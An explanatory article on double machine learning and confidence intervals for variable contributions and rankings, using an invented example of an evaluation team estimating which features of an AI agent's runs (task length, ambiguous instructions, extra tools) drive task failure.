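# Confidence intervals for variable contributions from double machine learning, and what they mean for rankings

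## What does it mean to say that one variable contributes more than another?

Double machine learning is a statistical method for estimating how much a variable contributes to an outcome. It uses flexible prediction models, such as random forests or neural networks, to adjust for the other variables in the data. Each estimate comes with a confidence interval, a range that reflects how much the estimate could vary by chance. Analysts who apply the method to several variables often rank the estimates by size and report only the ranking. Without the intervals, readers can't judge whether the differences between the estimates could be due to chance.

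The following example is invented. An evaluation team has logs of 2,500 runs by an AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions such as searching files or running code. The agent failed in 12% of the runs, or 300 of them. For each run the log records whether the task was long, whether the instructions were ambiguous and whether the agent had extra tools beyond its standard set. The team wants to know which of these features adds most to failure, and double machine learning gives these estimates, in percentage points of the failure rate:

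| Feature of the run | Estimated effect | Standard error | 95% interval | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long task | 6.0 | 1.5 | 3.1 to 8.9 | 1 |
| Ambiguous instructions | 4.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 to 7.2 | 2 |
| Extra tools | 1.0 | 1.3 | -1.5 to 3.5 | 3 |

A summary slide would probably show only the variables' names and ranks. An ordering like this one, made from the estimates alone, is a point ranking.

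### From 2,500 logs to a claim about the agent

The 2,500 runs are a sample from the population the team cares about, which is all the runs the agent would make for such users under the same conditions. The team can see that long tasks failed more often in these logs by counting, but it has to infer that they fail more often in the population, and that inference can be wrong.

The choice between the two can change a comparison. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, separates a language model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The intervals for the wider universe are larger because they also account for chance in which questions went into the benchmark. Some pairs of models differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider universe.

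The estimand is the exact quantity in the population that an analysis is meant to estimate. In *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to name at least the population, the actions they compare and the outcome. Without these, they warn, sophisticated tools produce a precise answer that nobody can use. For long tasks, the estimand could be the failure rate if every run had a long task, minus the failure rate if every run had a short one.

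Even that leaves gaps, which Hernán and colleagues address by describing the randomised trial that would answer the question. This is easy for extra tools, because a coin toss could decide whether the agent gets them. (The effect of granting the tools still differs from the effect of the agent using them, and the team has to choose which to estimate.) Task length is harder, because a shorter task might be the same job cut into pieces or a different, smaller job. Two teams could choose different interpretations, or different cutoffs between long and short, and both would report "the effect of long tasks".

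The 6.0 in the table is an estimate of the estimand. Another 2,500 runs would have given a different estimate, perhaps 4.9 or 7.2. The standard error, 1.5 here, is the estimated spread of such estimates over repeated samples of the same size. If the estimates are normally distributed around the true value, about 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard errors of it. The 95% confidence interval is therefore 6.0 ± 1.96 × 1.5, or about 3.1 to 8.9. Standard errors of this kind usually shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the team would need about 10,000 runs to halve the interval's width. Most of the procedure in double machine learning is there to produce a trustworthy standard error.

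### What the 95% refers to

Jerzy Neyman introduced confidence intervals in 1934 and used the percentage to describe the procedure that produces them. When a 95% procedure is applied to many samples, 95% of the resulting intervals contain the true value. The percentage that actually contain it is the procedure's coverage. If only 80% of intervals labeled 95% contain the true value, their coverage is 80% and they are too narrow.

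The true effect of long tasks is a fixed number, and the 95% confidence interval from 3.1 to 8.9 either contains it or does not. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland et al., 2016) therefore rejects the claim that the true effect has a 95% chance of lying between these two values. Assigning a probability to this particular interval would require a further assumption, a prior distribution for how plausible each effect size was before the data came in. The paper also points out that the 95% holds only if every assumption behind the calculation is correct.

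If the team repeated the study with 2,500 fresh runs, the new estimate would have about an 83% chance of falling inside the old 95% interval under ideal conditions. The chance is below 95% because both estimates vary from sample to sample.

Training seems to do little to prevent these mistakes. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals read statistical results. In one, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.4. About 2% recognised all six as false, and experience made no meaningful difference. Later critics disputed parts of that questionnaire, so the 2% figure may understate how well people understand intervals, but surveys with other questions also found high error rates.

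The interval for extra tools, -1.5 to 3.5, includes zero, so a reader may make a different mistake and conclude that extra tools have no effect. *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* (2026), a guide for authors and reviewers, lists this among the habits its field should drop. The data are compatible with no effect, but also with extra tools adding 3 points to the failure rate, which would be a quarter of all failures. Showing the interval, which a slide with only three names and ranks leaves out, does seem to help. In work that Lytsy and colleagues review, 39% of Australian students took a non-significant result to mean "no effect" when they saw it as a significance test, against 13% when they saw a confidence interval.

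### Confounding

A confidence interval accounts for chance, but not for other differences between the runs being compared. For example, users who set long tasks may also write vaguer instructions, in which case long tasks fail more often partly because the instructions are vague. This is called confounding. The feature under study is associated with something else that affects the outcome, so a raw comparison mixes the two effects.

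Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the true effects are 6.0 points for long tasks and 4.5 for ambiguous instructions, and that they add up. Half of the tasks are long. Instructions are ambiguous in 60% of the long tasks and 20% of the short ones, while extra tools are equally common in every group. The raw gap in failure rate between long and short tasks is then 6.0 + 4.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 7.8 points, of which 1.8 come from ambiguous instructions. The raw gap between ambiguous and clear instructions also grows, from 4.5 to 7.0 points, because 75% of the ambiguous runs have long tasks and only 33% of the clear ones do. Both effects therefore look too large, and the difference between them shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.8. Ten times as many logs would narrow the interval around 7.8 but would not move it to 6.0.

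The usual remedy is adjustment, which in its simplest form means comparing long and short tasks among runs with equally clear instructions. This corrects only for variables that the log records. If inexperienced users set longer tasks and also make other mistakes that no column captures, the estimate remains biased, and the standard error does not reflect that bias. But if length itself makes instructions vague, because a long task has more to specify, then vagueness is one of the ways length causes failure, and adjusting for it would remove part of the effect that the team wanted to measure.

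In studies of real coding agents, whether longer runs are associated with failure or success depends on which runs are compared. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar et al., 2025) found that failed runs took 12.6% to 82.5% more steps than successful ones, depending on the agent and the benchmark. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the same 500 programming tasks and found the same pattern within each agent, with failed runs 14.0% to 111.9% longer. But when it compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs. They were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not.

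They attribute this to task difficulty, since hard tasks take more steps and fail more often. The reversed result doesn't isolate the effect of run length either, because the runs within a task come from different agents, and a more capable agent may both work longer and succeed more often. Mehtiyev and Assunção acknowledge this and conclude that run length is an ambiguous signal of failure. An analyst who ranked run length high among the "drivers of failure" could have misled readers even with a very small standard error.

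### Three questions that share the name attribution

So far "contribution" has meant the effect of changing a feature. People also use attribution, or feature importance, for two other things. One is predictive importance, how much a variable helps to predict the outcome. The other is model reliance, how much a particular fitted model uses the variable. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, argue that these are separate scientific questions and not rival measurements of one quantity. They pin each one down by what zero would mean:

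- A variable has no causal effect if the distribution of the outcome stays the same whatever value someone sets the variable to.
- It has no predictive importance if the best achievable prediction error is the same with and without it.
- A fitted model does not rely on it if changing that input never changes the model's output.

A variable's predictive importance and its causal effect can disagree completely. Suppose long tasks cause failure only by filling up the agent's working memory, and the log records when the memory is full. Adding task length to a prediction model that already includes the memory column doesn't improve its predictions, so length has zero predictive importance. Yet shortening the tasks would prevent failures. Raskutti and colleagues give a simpler version of this example, a chain in which X determines M and M determines Y.

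A variable can also predict an outcome well without affecting it. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) lists the top ten features for predicting agent failure, ordered by the size of their regression weights. For one coding agent, SWE-agent, the list includes whether the run reached the step where the agent submits its work, with a weight of +0.29 towards success. This feature is useful for prediction, but forcing a stuck agent to submit would not necessarily make its work correct. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, built small simulated systems to show such cases. A variable caused by the outcome scored high on SHAP, a popular method that divides a model's predictions among its inputs, although changing that variable would not change the outcome.

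Model reliance can differ from predictive importance when two columns carry the same information. Suppose the log records a task's expected duration in minutes in one column and in hours in another. Removing either column doesn't reduce accuracy, so each has zero predictive importance given the other. A fitted model may still put half its weight on each column or all of it on one, with identical predictions, so reliance is a property of the particular model. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) gives a simulated example in which several models all predict well but their reliance on the same variable ranges from low to high.

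Even without confounding or duplicates, the ranking can depend on whether we ask about causal effects or prediction. Suppose one run in twenty has a long task, half of the runs have ambiguous instructions, and the two features are unrelated. If their effects are 6.0 and 4.5 points and are additive, long tasks have the larger causal effect, but they are too rare to improve prediction much. Leaving out a yes-or-no feature raises the best achievable mean squared error by its squared effect times the share of runs with the feature times the share without it. This increase is about three times as large for ambiguous instructions as for long tasks. A team that wants to forecast failures and a team that wants to prevent them on long tasks should therefore expect different but correct rankings from the same logs.

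Neither the name of a method nor the dataset determines which question an analysis answers. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, point out that the SHAP formula can describe one model's predictions or the true relationship between the inputs and the outcome, depending on which function goes into it. Similarly, the same dataset can support a description, a prediction or a causal contrast (*The Statistical Compass*, 2026). Published papers often shift from one of these to another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) quotes a sentence of a kind found in applied work, "Feature i is more important than feature j for the underlying phenomenon", and objects that no standard attribution method supports it without strong further assumptions.

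The questions have the same answer under some conditions. Raskutti and colleagues show that if chance alone decides a variable's value, as in a randomised experiment, then the variable is associated with the outcome exactly when it has a causal effect. If the team had handed out extra tools by coin toss, a plain comparison of failure rates would have answered the causal question. The same comparison is not a reliable answer when the data are logs of what users happened to do.

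### Why the order has an uncertainty of its own

Ranking long tasks above ambiguous instructions means claiming that the effect of long tasks minus the effect of ambiguous instructions is greater than zero. The estimated difference is 1.5 points, and like any estimate, it would vary from sample to sample. The slide with three ranks implies three such claims, about differences of 1.5, 3.5 and 5.0 points, and presents them all as equally certain. A ranking of ten variables implies 45 such claims.

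Neuhof and Benjamini (2024), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, note that people often act on a variable's rank rather than its value, and they measured how unstable ranks can be. They took one trained model of bicycle rentals, drew 1,000 samples of 50 observations each, and ranked the variables by their SHAP values in every sample. One order appeared in 69.4% of the samples. Another, with month and working day in different positions, appeared in 29.1%. The model stayed the same, so changing the data used for the explanation was enough to change the ranking. Fifty observations is a small sample, and the ranking would change less often with a larger one, though how much less depends on how close the true values are.

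The separate intervals do not show how uncertain a difference is. Greenland and colleagues give an example with two independent studies whose 95% intervals are 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84. A direct test of the difference gives P = 0.03, meaning that if the two true values were equal, a gap at least this large would turn up about 3% of the time. Many readers would still call the results indistinguishable because the intervals overlap. Greenland and colleagues advise estimating the difference itself and giving it its own interval. The agent team's estimates for long tasks and ambiguous instructions come from the same 2,500 runs, so their errors may be related. If the errors rise and fall together, the difference is more certain, and if they move in opposite directions, it is less certain. The table does not show which is the case.

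## How does double machine learning produce a valid interval for one variable?

The agent team's estimate for long tasks, 6.0 points with a standard error of 1.5, comes from a statistical model with two equations. One describes which runs fail, the other which runs have long tasks:

Y = Dθ + g(X) + U

D = m(X) + V

| Symbol | Meaning | In the agent logs |
|---|---|---|
| Y | The outcome | 1 if the run failed, 0 if it succeeded |
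| D | The feature under study | 1 for a long task, 0 for a short one |
| X | Everything else on record | Ambiguous instructions, extra tools and any other column |
| θ | The effect of D on Y | Estimated at 0.06, or 6.0 points |
| g(X) | The part of the outcome that depends on X | How often such runs fail apart from the effect of length |
| m(X) | The expected value of D given X | The share of long tasks among runs with these other features |
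| U, V | What is left over | Failures and task lengths that the rest of each equation doesn't predict |

U averages zero for every combination of X and D, and V averages zero for every X. Statisticians call the model partially linear because D enters through one number, θ, while g and m can have any shape. The estimand is θ, and g and m are nuisance functions because the team must estimate them only in order to estimate θ. Reading θ as a causal effect also requires that X contain every confounder.

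If X contained only two other columns from the log, ordinary regression would probably be enough. But if X also includes the text of each request and the user's history, the shape of g is unknown, and a flexible prediction model is the natural way to learn it. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, showed how to use such models and still get a valid interval for θ.

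### Why a good prediction of g is not enough

Training a model ĝ (the hat marks an estimate), subtracting its predictions from the outcome, and regressing the remainder on D does not give a valid interval, even when ĝ predicts well.

Flexible models rely on regularisation, which pulls their predictions towards something simpler to avoid fitting noise. This reduces variance but adds some bias. Suppose the model shrinks the effect of ambiguous instructions from its true 4.5 points to 3.0. This leaves 1.5 points of failure unadjusted for in every ambiguous run. In the earlier example, instructions were ambiguous in 60% of long tasks and 20% of short ones, so the leftover falls mostly on long tasks. The estimated effect of long tasks is then 6.0 + 1.5 × (0.6 − 0.2) = 6.6 points, because the model's error has let some of the confounding back in.

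More data reduces this regularisation bias, but too slowly. The standard error shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of runs. The error of a flexible model, and the bias it causes, typically shrink more slowly, perhaps like 1/n^(1/4). At that rate, 16 times as many runs cut the standard error to a quarter but the bias only to a half, so the bias doubles relative to the standard error. The interval narrows faster than its centre approaches the true value, so its coverage gets worse as the sample grows.

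Chernozhukov and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data in which g is a smooth function of a few variables, which should suit the random forest they use to learn g. The estimates of θ still fall well to one side of the true value.

### Predicting the feature as well as the outcome

The remedy is to train a second model, which predicts D from X. This is the "double" in double machine learning. The analyst then:

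1. predicts the outcome from X alone, which gives an expected failure rate ℓ(X) for runs of that kind, whatever their length;
2. predicts D from X, which gives m(X);
3. subtracts each prediction from the actual value and regresses the outcome residuals on the feature residuals.

The slope of that last regression is the estimate of θ. In ordinary linear regression, the same three steps give exactly the coefficient on D from a regression on D and X together (the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem). Double machine learning keeps the steps but replaces the linear models with flexible ones.

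The earlier shrunken model shows why this works. Among ambiguous runs, 75% have long tasks. If m is correct, a long task in this group has a residual of 0.25 and a short one has −0.75. The 1.5 unexplained points are the same for every run in the group, so they cancel when multiplied by the residuals, which average 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0. If m is also somewhat wrong and predicts 70% long tasks, the residuals average 0.05 and a little of the error remains, but the estimate for long tasks is off by only about 0.1 points, compared with 0.6 before.

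Chernozhukov and colleagues make this general by splitting the estimation error into three parts. They train the models on one half of the data and estimate θ on the other half, which has n runs. They also multiply the error by √n, so that ordinary chance error keeps a constant size as the sample grows:

√n (θ̂ − θ) = a* + b* + c*

- a* = (1/E[V²]) × (1/√n) Σ VᵢUᵢ
- b* = (1/E[V²]) × (1/√n) Σ (m̂(Xᵢ) − m(Xᵢ)) (ĝ(Xᵢ) − g(Xᵢ))
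- c* collects the remaining terms, such as (1/√n) Σ Vᵢ (ĝ(Xᵢ) − g(Xᵢ))

E[·] is the average over the population and Σ a sum over the runs. The first part, a*, is chance. It is a sum of independent terms that average zero, so it approaches a normal distribution, and it would be there even if someone handed the team the true g and m. The second part, b*, is what remains of the regularisation bias, and it contains the *product* of the two models' errors. If each error shrinks like n^(−0.3), neither is fast enough alone, but their product shrinks like n^(−0.6), which beats 1/√n. (The third part is the reason for splitting the data, of which more below.)

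Some round numbers give a sense of scale. Let D and U each have a standard deviation of 1 and let n be 10,000, so that the standard error is about 1/√10,000 = 0.01. Let each model have a typical error of 0.05. The naive bias can then approach 0.05, or five standard errors, if X predicts D very well. The bias of the residual method is at most 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, a quarter of a standard error, if X predicts D only weakly. It grows when X predicts D better, because less variation in D is left to learn from. A fair comparison holds that fixed. Here the correlation between D and m(X) is 0.5:

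| Method | Standard error | Largest possible bias | Coverage of a 95% interval at that bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.0100 | 0.0250 | 29% |
| Residual on residual | 0.0115 | 0.0033 | 94% |

The residual method has the larger standard error, yet its interval is the one to trust.

### Neyman orthogonality

The property that turns two errors into their product is Neyman orthogonality. Neyman described it in 1959.

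An estimator of this kind solves an estimating equation: it picks the θ for which some average over the data equals zero. The naive method sets the average of (Y − θD − g(X)) × D to zero. The residual method does the same with (Y − ℓ(X) − θ(D − m(X))) × (D − m(X)). Now replace the true nuisance functions with slightly wrong ones and ask how far the population average moves away from zero. The equation is Neyman-orthogonal if, for small errors, the average doesn't move to first order. In symbols, with ψ for the expression being averaged, η for the true nuisance functions and Δ for any error in them,

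d/dλ E[ψ(θ, η + λΔ)] = 0 at λ = 0.

A parabola behaves the same way at its lowest point. Moving 0.05 away from the minimum of y = x² raises y by only 0.0025, while moving 0.05 up a line with slope 1 raises y by 0.05.

*An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026) gives the derivative for both equations. The derivative for the naive equation is −E[Δg(X) × D], which is generally not zero when X and D are related. The derivative for the residual method has three terms. Each multiplies an error that depends only on X by a residual that averages zero at every value of X, so all three terms are zero.

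### Cross-fitting

Orthogonality doesn't protect against the problem that arises when a model predicts runs it was trained on. Flexible models partly memorise their training data, so their errors on those runs are related to the runs' chance deviations. The terms in c* then no longer average out.

Chernozhukov and colleagues construct an extreme case. Their ĝ is the true g plus a tiny share of each observation's own deviation from it:

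ĝ(Xᵢ) = g(Xᵢ) + (Yᵢ − g(Xᵢ)) / N^(1/2 − ε)

This is an excellent predictor by the usual standards, because its error shrinks almost as fast as 1/√N. With N = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the share is 1/10,000^0.4, or 2.5%. But the deviation Yᵢ − g(Xᵢ) contains the effect of D, so subtracting ĝ removes 2.5% of the effect the team wants to measure. If θ is 1 and the standard error is 0.01, the estimate is off by 2.5 standard errors, and this multiple grows with N.

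Using separate data for the two jobs solves this. A model trained on other runs can't have memorised this one, so given that model, each term in c* averages zero and the sum shrinks toward zero as the model improves. In the paper's simulation, splitting the data removes the bias completely. A single split uses only half of the data for the estimate, so cross-fitting swaps the halves, repeats the estimation and combines the results.

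Ahrens and colleagues isolate the effect of cross-fitting in a simulation where every method uses an orthogonal equation. The simulation is an instrumental-variables problem, where the analyst estimates the effect of D using other variables that shift D and affect the outcome only through it. There are 200 such variables, of which six matter, and 1,000 observations. With boosted trees (a model built from many small decision trees), none of the 1,000 simulated 95% intervals contained the true value without cross-fitting, compared with 95.9% when cross-fitting was used.

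### The procedure and the interval

For the agent team, with five folds, the whole procedure is as follows.

1. Divide the 2,500 runs at random into five folds of 500.
2. Set one fold aside. Train both models, ℓ̂ and m̂, on the other 2,000 runs.
3. Use them to predict failure and task length for the 500 runs set aside, and record the residuals.
4. Repeat until every run has residuals from models that never saw it.
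5. Regress the outcome residuals on the feature residuals, over all 2,500 runs together, to get θ̂.
6. Compute the standard error from the same residuals.

In step 5, one could also estimate θ within each fold and average the five results. Chernozhukov and colleagues generally recommend pooling the folds instead, which is more stable in small samples.

Step 6 uses the influence function, which gives the amount by which each observation moves the estimate. Here that amount is VᵢUᵢ/E[V²], divided by N. Suppose a run had a long task and the second model had predicted a 60% chance of one, so V = 0.4. Given all the run's features, including its length, it had a 15% chance of failing, and it failed, so U = 0.85. If E[V²] is 0.19 and N is 2,500, this run moves the estimate up by 0.4 × 0.85/0.19/2,500, or about 0.07 percentage points. A run whose length was almost certain from its other features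 has V close to zero and barely moves the estimate.

The estimate is the true value plus the sum of these small movements, so their variance gives its standard error:

σ² = E[V²U²] / (E[V²])²

standard error = σ̂/√N

95% interval = θ̂ ± 1.96 × σ̂/√N

A failure rate of 12% gives Y a standard deviation of about 0.325, and U has nearly the same standard deviation if X and D predict little of Y. With a standard deviation of 0.43 for V, the standard error is 0.325/(0.43 × √2,500) = 0.015, which is the team's 1.5 points. If X had predicted task length better, V would have been smaller and the interval would have been wider.

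The formula has no term for the uncertainty in ℓ̂ and m̂, even though both models would come out differently in another sample. In large samples, orthogonality and cross-fitting together make their errors negligible next to a*, so the analyst can compute the standard error as if the nuisance functions were known.

### When the effect differs between runs

The partially linear model assumes that θ is the same for every run, but long tasks might harm some kinds of run more than others. In that case, for a yes-or-no feature, the residual method estimates a weighted average of the effects, with weight m(X)(1 − m(X)), so runs with close to a 50% chance of a long task count most. Suppose half of the runs have a 50% chance of a long task and an effect of 8 points, and the other half have a 95% chance and an effect of 2 points. The average effect is 5 points, but the weighted average that the residual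 method estimates is 7.0.

A team that wants the plain average effect over all runs therefore needs a different estimating equation, usually augmented inverse probability weighting (AIPW). The first model now predicts each run's chance of failure twice, once as if its task were long and once as if it were short, and the analyst takes the difference. To correct for the model's errors, the analyst adds the residual divided by m(X) to this difference for a long-task run, or subtracts the residual divided by 1 − m(X) for a short-task run, and then averages the results over all runs. If similar runs have long tasks only a quarter of the time, a long-task run's residual gets a weight of 4, because the run also represents three similar runs with short tasks. This equation is also Neyman-orthogonal, and its bias again depends on a product of errors. With cross-fitting, AIPW is the double machine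 learning estimator of the average effect.

Ahrens and colleagues tested the predicted differences and the weights separately on simulated data modelled on 9,915 US households. Regression adjustment used only the predicted differences, and inverse weighting used only the weights. Both methods estimated the average effect of eligibility for a 401(k) retirement plan on a household's net financial assets, which was about $6,889 in the simulation.

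| Estimator | Orthogonal | Cross-fitted | Bias | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPW (double machine learning) | Yes | Yes | $47 | 94.5% |
| AIPW | Yes | No | $142 | 91.1% |
| Regression adjustment | No | Yes | $595 | 83.4% |
| Regression adjustment | No | No | $644 | 81.5% |
| Inverse weighting | No | Yes | $756 | 85.1% |
| Inverse weighting | No | No | $747 | 85.3% |

Orthogonality made most of the difference here, whereas cross-fitting was decisive in the instrumental-variables simulation. If anything, the comparison overstates how well the intervals in the four non-orthogonal rows would do in practice, because they use the true spread of the estimates over the 10,000 simulated datasets, which an analyst with one dataset wouldn't know.

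Researchers in other fields reach the same estimate under different names. Karim (2026), in *Three routes to one answer*, compares AIPW and double machine learning with targeted maximum likelihood estimation (TMLE), which adjusts the outcome predictions until the correction term is zero. All three have the same influence function and are equivalent in large samples. On data from 1,566 smokers, of whom 403 quit, six versions of these methods gave estimates of 3.32 to 3.39 kg for the effect of quitting on body weight, and each interval extended about 0.9 kg either way. With the models and folds held fixed, switching between AIPW and TMLE moved the estimate by at most 0.01 kg. Single runs of five software implementations differed by up to 0.18 kg, which Karim finds compatible with differences in how they fitted the models and randomly split the data.

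### The conditions

The main condition is that the product of the two models' errors must shrink faster than 1/√n. This holds if each error shrinks faster than 1/n^(1/4), or if one shrinks more slowly and the other shrinks fast enough to compensate. The residual-on-residual version also requires the squared error of m̂ to shrink faster than 1/√n, because m̂ goes into both sets of residuals. A good model of the outcome therefore can't make up for a poor model of D.

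If the team had assigned extra tools by coin toss, it would know that m is 0.5 for every run. With no error in m, the product of the two errors would be zero, and the outcome model would only have to converge to the truth as the number of runs grows, however slowly.

Chernozhukov and colleagues work out the condition for the lasso, a form of linear regression that keeps only some of the variables. Suppose g really depends on 200 variables and m on 5, with 10,000 observations. Ignoring logarithmic factors, with cross-fitting the product of the two counts, 1,000, must be much smaller than the sample size. Without cross-fitting, the sum of their squares must be much smaller than the sample size. That sum is over 40,000, so 10,000 observations would be far too few.

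A rate of this kind describes what happens as samples grow, so no single dataset can confirm it. Proofs that a method achieves this rate assume some structure, such as few relevant variables or a smooth function. Ahrens and colleagues warn that many of these guarantees don't extend to off-the-shelf software with default settings, which is one reason intervals can be too narrow.

The basic theory also assumes independent observations. If one user contributed 300 of the runs, those runs probably resemble each other, so training a model on some of them leaks information about the others. The analyst should then put all of a user's runs in the same fold and compute a standard error that allows for correlation within users.

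Finally, the data need common support, meaning that comparable runs exist with and without the feature. For the average effect, m(X) must stay away from 0 and 1. If every request to migrate a database is a long task, the logs contain no short migrations, and the outcome model has to extrapolate any estimate for them. Extreme weights are an early sign of this problem. For example, a long-task run with m(X) = 0.02 gets a weight of 50. Karim recommends checking support before choosing an estimator, and reporting the distribution of m̂(X) in each group, the share of extreme values and any rule for capping them. Among the smokers, the estimated probability of quitting ran from 0.044 to 0.759, well within the preset limits of 0.025 and 0.975. In a well-known set of job-training data, enforcing common support meant discarding 84% to 89% of the sample, and without it the three methods gave very different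 estimates. The problem is harder to see in the partially linear model, because runs with a predictable D drop out of its weighted average, but that model also fails if X predicts D perfectly.

### What "asymptotically valid" promises

Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the interval is asymptotically valid, meaning that its coverage approaches 95% as the sample grows. They also prove the stronger, uniform result that coverage approaches 95% even if the population at each sample size is the least favourable one that meets the conditions. The theorem doesn't give the sample size at which coverage gets close to 95%, so it doesn't guarantee that 2,500 runs are enough.

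Chernozhukov, Newey and Singh (2021), in *A Simple and General Debiased Machine Learning Theorem with Finite Sample Guarantees*, address that gap. For a sample of any size n, they bound how far the distribution of the estimate can be from the normal curve behind the 1.96. With probability 1 − ε, the largest difference between the two cumulative probabilities is at most

0.4748 × (κ/σ)³/√n + Δ/√(2π) + ε.

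The first term arises from averaging a finite number of observations. It depends on how heavy the tails of the influence function are, measured by κ³, the average of its absolute value cubed. For 2,500 runs with a 12% failure rate, the term would be around 0.03. The second term, Δ, contains the errors of the two nuisance models, both separately and as √n times their product. Any learning method can be used, because only its mean squared error enters the bound. The theorem also covers effects at a particular value of a variable, such as the effect of a treatment at age 40, but the intervals for these effects shrink more slowly than 1/√n.

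The bound is numerically very loose. Its basic form multiplies the model errors by 3L/(εσ), where L is the number of folds. With five folds, ε = 0.05 and σ = 1, that factor is 300. For 10,000 observations and two errors of 0.05, the product term alone is 0.25 × 300 = 75, although the bound is on a difference between two probabilities, which can never exceed 1. A refined version doesn't multiply the product term but still multiplies the separate errors by about 90. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying what has to be small than for certifying a particular interval.

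The same paper's simulations used only 100 observations and a neural network as the outcome model. The 95% intervals for the effect at three values of a variable contained the true effect 92% to 95% of the time with the two narrower settings for how much neighbouring data to include, and 85% to 88% of the time with the widest. These results are encouraging for small samples, but they come from one simple design with four background variables.

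### Choices that move the estimate

The analyst has to make several choices that the theory does not settle, including the number of folds. This number makes no difference in very large samples. Ahrens and colleagues suggest five or ten folds, and more if the sample is small, so that each model has enough data to train on.

The estimate depends on how the data are randomly split into folds. In data on 656 households, Ahrens and colleagues estimated how much a hospital stay raised medical spending, using five different splits. For one group of patients, the estimates ranged from $3,204 to $3,486, a spread of about 30% of the standard error. They recommend repeating the split and reporting the median estimate, with a standard error that widens the interval when the splits disagree. To calculate it, the analyst takes the squared standard error from each split, adds the squared distance between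 that split's estimate and the median estimate, and takes the square root of the median of these sums.

The choice of prediction model can matter far more. Ahrens and colleagues re-analysed 258,352 job postings from Amazon's MTurk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to estimate how pay affects the time it takes to fill a job. They used twelve versions of the nuisance models, and the estimates of θ ranged from −3.9 to 2.1. Cross-fitting makes every prediction for data the model hasn't seen, so researchers can use the accuracy of those predictions to choose among the versions without fitting more models. The three boosted-tree models explained about 85% of the variation in the outcome and 74% of the variation in pay in the unseen data. The neural networks, which produced both of the extreme estimates, explained less than 4% and less than 22%. The boosted trees gave estimates of θ between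 −0.061 and −0.040, and a weighted combination of all twelve models gave −0.054, with a standard error of 0.020.

The two extreme estimates had standard errors above 3. All twelve 95% intervals include −0.05, so the models' results are much more consistent than they appear from the point estimates alone.

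## How are intervals obtained for the predictive importance of each variable?

The interval from 3.1 to 8.9 points for long tasks describes an effect. A team that only wants to forecast which runs will fail needs to estimate how much each variable improves the forecast instead. Statisticians define this improvement in several ways. Each definition needs its own method for computing intervals, and different definitions can rank the same variables differently.

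### Leaving one variable out

The simplest definition is the accuracy that a forecast loses when the analyst removes a variable and refits the model without it. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, write this leave-one-out importance as the increase in mean squared error:

importance of j = E[(Y − μ₋ⱼ(X))²] − E[(Y − μ(X))²]

μ(X) is the best possible prediction of the outcome from all the variables, and μ₋ⱼ(X) is the best possible prediction without variable j. Dividing the result by the variance of the outcome gives the loss in R-squared, which is the share of the variance that a prediction explains. Because both predictions are the best possible, the estimand is a property of the population and doesn't depend on which algorithm the analyst uses. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (2020) extends the idea from R-squared to other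 measures of accuracy.

The analyst can estimate it with cross-fitting:

1. In each round, train two models, one with all the variables and one without variable j.
2. For each run in the fold set aside, subtract the squared error of the full model from the squared error of the smaller one.
3. Average the differences over all runs and divide by the variance of the outcome.
4. Compute the standard error from the spread of the differences between runs.

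Estimating a variable's effect requires a second model that predicts the variable itself, but estimating its predictive importance does not. A fitted model's mean squared error exceeds that of the best possible model only by the average squared difference between their predictions. If these differences shrink faster than 1/n^(1/4) for the models with and without the variable, their squares become negligible next to the standard error.

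Averaging the squared gaps between the two models' fitted predictions lacks this protection. The average would equal the leave-one-out importance if both models were perfect, but errors in the full model have a first-order effect on it. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) adds a correction, 2(Y − μ̂)(μ̂ − μ̂₋ⱼ), to each squared gap, and the sum is exactly the difference in step 2.

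If the invented numbers from the confounding example hold for the agent team, removing task length lowers the explained share of the variance in failure by 0.7 percentage points, and removing ambiguity lowers it by 0.4 points. Both drops are small because two yes-or-no features can't predict much of whether a particular run fails. With 2,500 runs, and estimates that happened to equal the true values, the 95% intervals would be about 0.1 to 1.4 points for task length and −0.1 to 0.9 points for ambiguity.

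The interval for the importance of ambiguity now includes zero, although the interval for its effect, 1.8 to 7.2 points, did not. This happens because importance here is proportional to the square of the effect, and squaring an estimate roughly doubles its relative error. An effect about three standard errors from zero therefore becomes an importance only about one and a half standard errors from zero. A team can be confident that a variable has an effect and still be unsure whether it helps the forecast.

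### Near-duplicates and the Shapley value

Suppose the log also records each task's planned number of steps and expected duration, which are both forecasts of its size. Planned steps alone explain 20% of the variance in failure, expected duration alone explains 19%, and the two together explain 21%. Removing planned steps reduces the explained variance by 21 − 19 = 2 percentage points, and removing expected duration reduces it by 21 − 20 = 1 point. Both variables could therefore rank near the bottom, although together they explain 21% of the variance.

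Verdinelli and Wasserman accept that these low scores are technically correct, because the team could drop either column with little loss of predictive accuracy. They worry that a reader will conclude from a low score that the outcome doesn't depend on the variable at all.

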